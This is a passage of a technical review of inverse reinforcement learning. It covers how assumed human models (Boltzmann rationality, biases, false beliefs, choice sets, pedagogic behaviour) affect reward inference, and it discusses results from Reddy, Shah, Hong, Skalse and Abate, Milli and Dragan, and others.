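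Both arguments apply to an observer who has only behaviour to go on, and they leave open what the observer could learn if someone supplied a few of the goals. If the impatient person says the far reward is worth 4 to them, the other two descriptions in the table are wrong. Whether the observer can apply what it learns to the person's other choices depends on how consistently they plan.

### Learning what people believe about the controls

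*Where Do You Think You're Going?* by Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumes that people plan nearly optimally but may be wrong about what their actions do. The method learns these beliefs from tasks with known goals, then uses them to interpret behaviour when the goal is unknown.

Suppose someone has mixed up two buttons and presses "left" to go right. An observer who assumes the person knows the controls will grow more confident with every press that the goal is on the left, while one who knows about the mix-up will grow just as confident, correctly, that it is on the right.

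Programs usually learn the dynamics of an environment from what happens after each action. Those records show what the button did, rather than what the person expected it to do. Reddy and colleagues instead work backwards from the person's choices. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and that the value Q of each action satisfies two equations:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

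V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

T is the person's belief about how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The reward R is known for the training tasks, so changing T changes Q, which changes the predicted actions. The program searches for the T that makes the recorded actions most likely, with a penalty for violating the first equation. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share one T.

With only one known task, the program could fit all of the person's actions with a model in which the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Adding tasks with different targets rules this out, since the same action can't lead straight to all of them.

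Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users with scrambled buttons in a 7 × 7 grid. Its estimates of the users' beliefs about the controls became more accurate with more training tasks, and the beliefs were much easier to learn when the scrambling was the same everywhere in the grid. Standard IRL failed to recover the users' rewards when it assumed that they knew the controls, but succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. A third method, which learned the rewards and beliefs together, beat random guessing but did much worse than learning the beliefs first from known goals. This fits the result on planner-reward pairs, because known goals remove most of the ambiguity that the joint method faces.

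Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. The program compared different settings of the game's physics and found that a slower game than the real one best explained how people played. To help, it worked out where the player's button press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. It could do this without knowing where the player wanted to land.

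With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They took 84 actions per minute, up from 18, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

It is less clear that the players believed the game was slower. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone with ordinary reaction times. The experiment compared assistance only with no assistance, so it can't separate the benefit of modelling the player from the benefit of slowing the craft. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. The fitted beliefs were useful for helping people, but their usefulness is weaker evidence of what those people thought.

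### Learning the whole planner

People make other errors besides holding false beliefs about controls. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that explains the missed deadline by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

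Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the entire planner, using a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers approximate the repeated Bellman update. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each action. If the reward is known, gradient descent makes repeated small adjustments to the network until the predicted actions match the person's. If the network is already trained, gradient descent adjusts the reward instead.

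The method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still leaves R and −R equally plausible, so Shah and colleagues tried two additional assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network trains on 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the program then infers the rewards behind another 1,000.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first trains on 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent. The program uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards behind 8,000 policies from the person, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

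They tested both on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. There were six simulated demonstrators: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two that were over- or underconfident that the likeliest outcome of a move would happen. Each also had a noisy version. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward. Averaged over each group of six, the results were:

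| Human model | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned assuming near-optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Both learned networks beat both assumed ones on average, but much of that gain came from learning whether the demonstrator was noisy. On demonstrators without noise, the learned networks did no better than the network trained to be optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because, in this task, an observer who assumes optimality will still find the best square if a biased demonstrator eventually reaches it.

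The clearest evidence that the method learned a systematic bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters, which were either naive or sophisticated. The network trained on known rewards scored about 99% on both types, while the Boltzmann-rational network scored 77% on the naive type and 75% on the sophisticated type. Without known rewards, the network that started from near-optimality scored 76% and 77%, almost no improvement over the Boltzmann-rational network.

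Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner scored 98% and the learned networks about 87%. The noisy demonstrators complicate that conclusion, because the exact planner did far worse on them than either learned network. An exact planner with a suitable amount of noise might have beaten all the others, but the experiments didn't include one.

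Another comparison supports Christiano's point about accuracy. When the network and the rewards were trained together without the near-optimal starting point, the inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Yet this version correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls moved, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. The exact planner predicted only 26%, but the reward it inferred earned 98% of the maximum. High accuracy is difficult because many squares have several equally good moves, but anyone choosing between these models by prediction alone would have picked the one with the worst reward.

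### One imitated policy for each goal

A system can avoid separating the planner from the reward if it only has to recognise which of several known goals a person is pursuing. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, train a separate imitation policy for each goal on recordings labelled with that goal. Given the start of a new path, the program compares each policy's actions with the observed ones:

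score(g) = −(1/T) × Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

Here T is the number of observed steps, and the goal with the highest score wins.

The motivating example is a person whose grocery store lies to the northeast and whose workplace lies to the southeast. They could reach the store equally quickly by going north or east first, but they always go north, through a park. One day they set off east. A recogniser that assumes only efficient walking assigns both destinations the same probability, while one trained on the person's earlier walks infers that they are going to work.

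In a grid version of this example, Elhadad and colleagues trained each policy on seven recorded paths. All three imitation methods identified the goal perfectly from the first 20–40% of a path. GRAQL, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to find out how to reach each goal, had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5, which is about chance. (F1 combines two kinds of classification error, and 1 is perfect.) During training, GRAQL had mostly taken routes that went east first for both goals.

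Their other grid tests used either shortest paths or paths with random extra turns that didn't change the route. With six possible goals, the average F1 scores were:

| Behaviour | Share of path seen | GRAQL | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Extra turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
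| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Adversarial imitation trains a policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings. Unlike cloning, it needs a simulator during training. On shortest paths, cloning had a lower average than GRAQL, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the full results from Elhadad and colleagues. A lower average is expected when cloning learns from only seven recordings and the optimality assumption happens to be true.

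Imitation had one advantage in the comparison, because its policies were trained on examples of the same habits that appeared in the test, whereas GRAQL learned only from the environment's reward. Scripts, rather than people, generated both the training and the test paths. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn a regular habit from a few recordings, but people's habits may be less regular.

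The scores also rank the goals without giving their probabilities. An assistant that waits until it is 99% sure of a goal would first have to convert the scores into probabilities, and Elhadad and colleagues list calibrated probabilities as future work.

### Goals that were not in the training data

Suppose the person in the walking example sets off for a pharmacy they have never visited. GRAIL has no policy for the pharmacy, so it will choose either the store or the workplace, even if both fit poorly. To recognise the pharmacy as the goal, GRAIL needs it on the list of goals and recorded walks there.

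The method of Reddy and colleagues can evaluate the pharmacy without such recordings. The learned beliefs describe what the person expects each action to do and don't depend on the destination, so the program can put a reward for reaching the pharmacy into the same equations and compute how this person would walk there. The simulated grid is evidence that this works. The Lunar Lander study doesn't test it, because the nine landing sites were also the training tasks.

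Shah and colleagues' planner takes any assignment of rewards to squares as input, so it doesn't need a list of goals. After training on known rewards, it averaged 90% on grids whose rewards it had not seen. But those grids came from the same random generator as the training grids, and each of the 7,000 training examples specified an action for every square, which is more data than anyone could collect from one person. The method also relies on people having the same biases in different tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

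Predicting the walk to the pharmacy also requires deciding why the person goes through the park. If they enjoy it, the park belongs in the reward function, and they will probably make a detour through it. If it is just a habit on trips to the store, it belongs in the planner and may not affect the new route. GRAIL can recognise trips to the store without distinguishing enjoyment from habit, but an assistant that plans the person's route needs this distinction to choose whether to include the park. More recordings of the same trip won't separate the two explanations, because both predict the same walk.

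## How far an error in the human model moves the inferred reward

Every human model is wrong to some degree, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, related the two errors. They measured the error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's true policy π* and the assumed policy π̃, and the error in the reward as ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. Their robot infers θ̃ by maximum likelihood, which picks the single θ that makes the recorded actions most probable, whereas Bayesian inference would keep a probability for every θ.

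Hong and colleagues chose not to measure how badly a robot performs with the inferred reward, because they can't know where the robot will use it. In some environments, even a tiny difference between two rewards leads to a large difference in performance.

### A small difference in the wrong place

The first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings, there is a human policy that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every situation and for every θ. This policy makes each recorded action the person's most likely choice, yet the person's true θ is far from the inferred one.

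In their example, a person picks one number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ). Someone with θ near 0 prefers numbers near 0, and someone with θ near 1 prefers numbers near 1. The robot assumes Boltzmann rationality. The person is indeed Boltzmann-rational, with one exception: if their θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around one particular number. Suppose that number is 0.99, and the robot sees the person pick it. The robot infers a θ near 1, but the true θ is near 0. (Hong and colleagues use exactly 1, where their formula gives zero reward for every θ in the range, but a number just below 1 makes the same point.)

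The model error is small because the interval is tiny. If the assumed model gives the interval a probability of one in a trillion, the real person lands in it about once in a thousand choices, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. The general proof puts a narrow interval like this around every recorded action. The proof requires continuous actions, because an option on a short list can't be shrunk in the same way.

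Under the theorem as printed, the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two values of θ. That can't always be true, because if θ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot infers 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25. The argument supports a bound of a quarter of the largest squared distance, which is still a large error.

The example is much less alarming if the robot sees more than one choice. In 999 cases out of 1,000 this person acts as the robot expects, so a long recording would point to a θ near 0. Even if the robot saw only the choice of 0.99, it would remain unsure if it used Bayes' rule, because that choice favours a θ near 1 over a θ near 0 by only 2.7 to 1. Hong and colleagues also consider such a person implausible, since the bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions and not the actions close to them.

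### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem gives a guarantee, provided that both policies are *strongly log-concave* in θ. To see what this demands, plot the log-probability of one action in one situation against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2) × θ², where c is a positive constant. It can't have two peaks or a flat stretch, and the same must hold for every action in every situation. Then:

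E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The average on the left is over the recordings the person might produce. The average on the right is over the situations the person visits, with θ at its true value. Halving the model error halves the upper limit on the reward error.

With plenty of data, the reasoning is short:

1. Under the assumed model, θ̃ fits the person's behaviour at least as well as θ* does, because the robot chose it for its fit.
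2. Moving from θ* to θ̃ can't improve the fit by more than the KL divergence at θ*, because a perfect fit would bring that divergence down to zero.
3. Strong log-concavity means that θ* fits worse than θ̃ by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

So (c/2) times the squared error is at most the KL divergence. This version of the argument needs the condition only for the assumed model, which a designer can check even though nobody can check a real person's policy for every θ.

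Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. Many choices work this way, but not all. In their 3 × 3 grid example, moving up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. A person who moves up could therefore have a θ of 1 or 9, and the robot may infer the wrong one.

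The bound is also loose where the action probabilities barely change with θ. In the earlier choice between an action worth θ and one worth nothing, with β = 1, this happens once θ reaches 10. If the range of θ includes 10, c is at most 0.000045 and 2/c is at least 44,000. A model error of 0.001 then allows a squared reward error of 44, or an error of 6.6 in either direction. With a finite list of actions, the condition can't hold over an unlimited range of θ, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all fall towards zero.

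Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for particular biases. If the person discounts by γ* and the robot assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most:

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃) × (1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount of 0.95 and a true one of 0.90, the bound is 80. A model that ignored the person and gave each action a 25% chance would have a divergence of at most ln 4, or 1.39. The bound falls below that only if the assumed discount is within about 0.002 of 0.90. The bound for false beliefs about the environment is no tighter. With the same four actions and a discount of 0.95, it is 640 if each move has a 30% chance of going wrong and the person believes the chance is 20%. These formulas show that a bigger bias allows a bigger error, but they can't establish that a real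 system is safe.

### What happened in simulation and with ten people

Because the bounds are loose, experiments give better evidence that reward errors stay small. Hong and colleagues built three grids of 8 × 4 squares, each with a goal worth θ = 3, a waypoint worth 1 and lava worth nothing. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The robot assumed that people were noisily optimal and considered 64 values of θ between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, so they headed for the goal past the lava even where the waypoint was closer and safe. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint.

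As either bias grew, the reward error rose less than proportionally to the KL divergence. Some of that flattening comes from the limited range of θ. With a true θ of 3 and a range of 1 to 4, the squared error can't exceed 4. In one grid, the reward error rose especially fast as the false belief about slipping got worse, but so did the KL divergence. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

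The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used. Here θ was the landing pad's horizontal position, and the simulated pilots either misjudged their thrusters or had not finished training.

For the last test, ten people played a version of the game with a few discrete actions. They tended to underestimate gravity, so they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloned policy on the pooled recordings and used it as the true human policy. The robot's assumed model followed the clone with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the team raised α step by step. Accuracy also improved in a reversed experiment, which kept the robot's model fixed and moved the demonstrator from the clone towards optimal play.

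This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about people. Mixing in more of the true policy is mathematically guaranteed to lower the KL divergence, so the only finding was that the reward error fell too. Real modelling work rarely brings every part of a model closer to the truth at once. A better account of gravity might come with a worse account of reaction times. The robot also had only one number to infer, and the "human" was an average of ten people. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

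### Errors that change the ranking of policies

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred reward by the decisions it supports. They treat two rewards as equivalent if both produce the same ranking of all possible policies. Under a weaker test, the rewards only need to have the same optimal policies.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person follows a behavioural model f, but the person follows g. Skalse and Abate call f robust to this mistake if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever f with reward R₁ produces the same behaviour as g with reward R₂. They also require f to identify the reward up to equivalence when f is the correct model, and to be able to produce every behaviour that g can. They assume the robot knows the person's policy exactly, so limited data causes no error.

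They applied this definition to three common models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and *maximum causal entropy*, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The table shows which mistakes leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

| Assumed model | Wrong level of randomness | Wrong discount | Wrong dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | No | No | No |
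| Boltzmann rationality | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum causal entropy | Yes | No | No |

A wrong β does no harm because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. If only the optimal policies have to match, the Boltzmann model is robust to more errors. It then works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. The optimality model isn't robust to any error, even under this weaker test.

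These results are all-or-nothing, and at the time Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured how far an error in the human model can move the inferred reward, and showed that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward.

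They rejected the ordinary distance between rewards, which is close to what Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing any decision. Conversely, a reward that is almost zero everywhere is very close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. They use a *STARC metric* instead, which takes three steps:

1. Remove the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking. One is *potential shaping*, which adds reward at one step and takes back an equivalent amount, after discounting, at the next. Another is a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves its average unchanged.
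2. Rescale what remains to length 1.
3. Halve the distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that values all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from any reward that does not. A small distance guarantees that optimising the wrong reward loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies, while a large distance allows a large loss.

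By this measure, if the assumed discount is wrong by any amount, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Suppose an evening out gives Ann a reward of 90 tonight and −100 tomorrow, while Ben gets 0 on both days. Both discount by 0.90 per day, so the evening is worth 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and they behave identically. A robot that assumes 0.95 therefore infers the same reward for both. But at 0.95 the evening is worth 90 − 95 = −5 to Ann and still 0 to Ben, so the robot must be wrong about at least one of them. If the true discount were 0.900 and the robot assumed 0.901, rewards of 4,500 tonight and −5,000 tomorrow would produce the same gap of 5. Even a tiny error in the discount is enough because the theorem allows rewards of any size.

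A wrong assumption about the dynamics has the same effect. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery floor lands directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One person gets a reward of 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gets −1 for landing directly right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, which also averages 1, so the two act alike on this floor. On a dry floor, where a step to the right always lands directly right, only the first person wants to step right. A robot that wrongly assumes the floor is dry can't tell which person it is watching.

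Skalse and Abate also show that if the assumed model is continuous, like the Boltzmann model, small changes in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two routes might take the left one 50.1% of the time. If the robot estimates 49.9% instead, it will infer that they prefer the right one. Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification, and recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other evidence about what people want.

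### How both conclusions can be true

The two groups allow different rewards. One could move gradually from Ben's reward to Ann's, through 9 tonight and −10 tomorrow, then 45 and −50, without changing the behaviour predicted at a discount of 0.90. The log-probabilities don't change along that line, so c is zero and the guarantee from Hong and colleagues doesn't apply. They exclude such cases by assuming that a single θ best explains the recordings. In their grids, θ is only the value of the goal, so no θ can add pleasure at one step and subtract it at the next.

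Skalse and Abate argue that assuming a single best θ is unrealistic and that strong log-concavity is opaque. But they accept that restricting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples. For example, if a person can be rewarded for only one transition in the whole environment, a wrong discount in the human model no longer changes which policies are best. The remaining rewards must still include the person's real goal, which is hard to ensure. A designer can be fairly sure that a pilot wants to reach a landing pad, but nobody can list in advance everything someone might want from their career.

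The measures of error also disagree about the near-indifferent walker. Suppose the AI infers a slight preference for right when the walker slightly prefers left. This is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible one by Skalse and Abate's, because theirs rescales rewards before comparing them. If the walker hardly cares, the smaller figure better reflects the harm. But a 50.1% rate could also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses very noisily, and the walker's choices alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. If the walker does care, a robot that acts on the reversed preference would do real damage.

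Hong and colleagues bound an average over recordings, while Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that holds for every reward, so one bad pair of rewards breaks it. Neither approach shows how often large errors would occur with real people. The experiments by Hong and colleagues give some reason to expect small errors in a narrow task with one or two unknown numbers. For open-ended goals, Skalse and Abate's counterexamples are the better guide, because a designer has no good reason to rule them out. Both groups study errors in a planner that someone has already specified. Armstrong and Mindermann posed a harder problem, in which the planner is entirely unknown.

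### Watching the same person in different environments

Ann and Ben act alike only because the bad morning exactly cancels the pleasure of the evening out. If an evening out led to a bad morning only half the time, it would be worth 90 − 45 = 45 to Ann and still nothing to Ben, and the robot could tell them apart. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by having the robot choose the conditions in which an expert demonstrates a task, for instance by changing the friction or mass of an object. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues add a rule for choosing environments that reveal the parts of the reward the robot knows least about.

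The main results assume a noisily optimal expert whose level of randomness the robot knows. An appendix relaxes this assumption to allow an expert who acts as if their goal were slightly different from the true one. Up to constant factors, the loss from using the inferred reward then has two parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The second equals the expert's own loss from acting suboptimally, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

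A wrong assumption about the expert's randomness belongs to the second part, and the loss it causes grows with the square of the relative error. The loss can be 25 times as large when the expert is 50% more consistent than assumed as when the expert is 10% more consistent. Skalse and Abate count this mistake as harmless because it doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. But Villin and colleagues include a bonus for unpredictability in their score, so a reward on the wrong scale lowers the robot's score by making it too random or too predictable.

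The guarantee in the appendix still requires one slightly wrong goal to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. An expert who misunderstands the task a little might fit this requirement. A person whose discount differs from the assumed one generally won't, which is why the patient planner inferred a different θ when the far reward moved closer. Changing the environment can expose that kind of mistake, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

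### Options the person never had

A robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

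The Boltzmann formula sums over the *choice set*, the list of things the person could have chosen. If the shopper saw only the flashy packet, they would buy it with probability 1 whatever their tastes, so the purchase reveals nothing about those tastes. Suppose the robot wrongly puts both packets in the choice set, with β = 5. It considers two hypotheses. A shopper who cares about quantity prefers the dull packet by one point, and one who cares about packaging prefers the flashy packet by one point. The purchase has probability 0.7% under the first hypothesis and 99.3% under the second, so the robot multiplies the odds in favour of packaging by 148. If the shopper really cares about quantity, the KL divergence between their behaviour and the robot's model of such a shopper is about 5. This is a very large error by the measure that Hong and colleagues use, even though the robot made only one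 mistake about what the shopper saw.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best path from one list, and the robot interpreted that choice using a different list. They sorted the mistakes by whether the robot's list left out paths the person had, included paths the person didn't have, or did both, and by whether the best path was available to the person. They ran 24 trials of each kind and compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the correct list.

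The median loss was zero in every group, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did, but the average losses varied much more. The worst group combined a mixed list with a best path that only the robot believed was available, and its losses could be ten times the largest in the most similar groups. The worst case arises when the person picks the better of two bad options. If the robot doesn't know about the worse one and imagines several good alternatives, the choice looks like the worst available. The robot then infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants.

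Some mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would choose the same path from either list, swapping the two lists exactly reverses the effect on performance. The expected loss is therefore zero when a list that is too short and the matching list that is too long are equally likely. The mistakes don't cancel if a designer always errs in the same direction, for example by always assuming that people notice everything on the shelf.

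Another test used a plausible human bias. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests a place to stop. The best of these paths was long and crossed some lava. In the robot's model, the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot therefore treated the choice as a rejection of this safer path, inferred a badly wrong reward and performed worse.

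A list that is too short has one practical advantage, which is that the robot can detect the error if it sees the person do something not on the list. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default. If the list is too long, the robot gets no such warning, because everything the person does is already on it.

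## People who teach the assistant or are still learning

The human models described so far represent a person who acts as if nobody were watching and whose habits stay the same. But in an assistance game, people benefit when the assistant understands their goal, so they may choose an action because of what it shows the assistant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. A person makes two items in any mix, and a robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

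This person does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A robot that assumes people ignore it will infer that θ is exactly 0.5. The error is small here, but the example proves that the best way to teach a robot running IRL can violate IRL's assumption about people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this from experienced users.

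### One walk, two readings

A *literal* person chooses actions for their direct reward, and a literal assistant assumes people do this. A *pedagogic* person also considers what a literal assistant will learn from each action. A *pragmatic* assistant assumes the person is pedagogic.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person who can reach a goal equally quickly over grass or pavement. Pavement is always allowed, and the assistant has to work out whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

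Suppose the assistant starts out 75% sure that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal assistant lowers its confidence to 60%, so its best guess is still that grass is allowed. A pragmatic assistant becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. Over many such walks, each assistant would guess correctly this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
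|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 62.5% | 100% |

### What teaching can gain

The bottom-right cell shows why pragmatic assistants are attractive. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) computed how well such a pair could do in a simulated kitchen. The person wants a particular dish but can't tell the robot which one. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread.

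In one case, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make this clear, so it switches to soup. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it fails to infer soup from the same actions.

The person's model is Boltzmann-rational, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the robot's belief. That effect depends on how the robot interprets the action, which depends in turn on how the person chooses. Fisac and colleagues resolve the circle by working backwards from the end of the task and finding, at each step, a choice rule and an interpretation that fit each other. With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right dish this often:

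| Person's rationality | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Every person in these tests was simulated and behaved as the robot expected, so the results show how much teaching helps when the person and the robot share a convention. They may not share one, because more than one convention can work. If a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, then "red means blue" is as consistent as "red means red". Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, but their method doesn't model this.

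### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan asked which mismatch is worse. They proved that, in any game with a shared reward, a pragmatic assistant with a literal person does no better than a literal assistant with a pedagogic person. The proof has three steps:

1. A pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal assistant would.
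2. By assumption, a literal assistant does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, since teaching is meant to help it.
3. A literal assistant is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic one would.

The theorem ranks the final outcomes but doesn't determine how much accuracy each wrong assumption loses, which a designer also needs to know. In the grass example, treating a literal person as a teacher lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, from 75% to 62.5%. Treating a teacher as literal lowers it by 25 points, from 100% to 75%. The pragmatic assistant is therefore the better choice in this example if more than a third of people teach.

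The evidence from real people is less favourable to pragmatic assistants. Milli and Dragan reused recordings of 60 online participants moving through grids to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could be safe or lose the participant 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own score. Others knew that a second person would watch their path and then play a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. This second group, the teachers, more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

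As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot inferred the rewards of literal people significantly less accurately than the literal robot inferred those of teachers. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with teachers, even though its model had been tuned to this kind of data and it had clearly done better in simulation. This second difference wasn't statistically significant.

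Part of the explanation is that not everyone told to teach does so. The literal model best described 89.7% of the people in the literal group, while the pedagogic model best described only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. That would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. The participants were also teaching another person, and might teach a machine differently.

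A model that mixed literal and pedagogic choices predicted the teachers' actions far better, but using it in the pragmatic robot didn't improve the inferred rewards. Milli and Dragan prove that a more predictive human model can be worse for inference. In their proof, six of the nine observations come from people with the second of two goals, but the observer's prior treats the goals as equally likely. The less accurate model gives better inferences because its error happens to offset the wrong prior. With the right prior, no human model does better on average than a perfectly accurate one. But real models are never perfect, and one can predict better than another just by getting routine details right.

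### One round of reasoning

Computing a full pragmatic solution is usually impractical. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in some games one round of reasoning is enough. Their robot builds up its human model in four stages:

1. A literal person chooses as if working alone.
2. A literal robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule on that assumption, then picks better responses more often than worse ones.
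3. A pedagogic person predicts the literal robot's response to each action and chooses the action with the best expected joint result.
4. The pragmatic robot uses the pedagogic person's probabilities as its human model and picks the best response.

In their block-building game, a literal robot that began with a probability of 1/4 on shape 1 would always build shape 2. Two blocks remain, one for each player. Shape 1 needs both at the side, and shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the imagined literal robot is fairly noisy (β = 1), the pedagogic person's options are worth:

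| Person's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Shape 2 | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has its own best action, although a person working alone on shape 2 would be indifferent. When the person places a block at the side, the pragmatic robot therefore infers that the goal is shape 1 and completes that shape.

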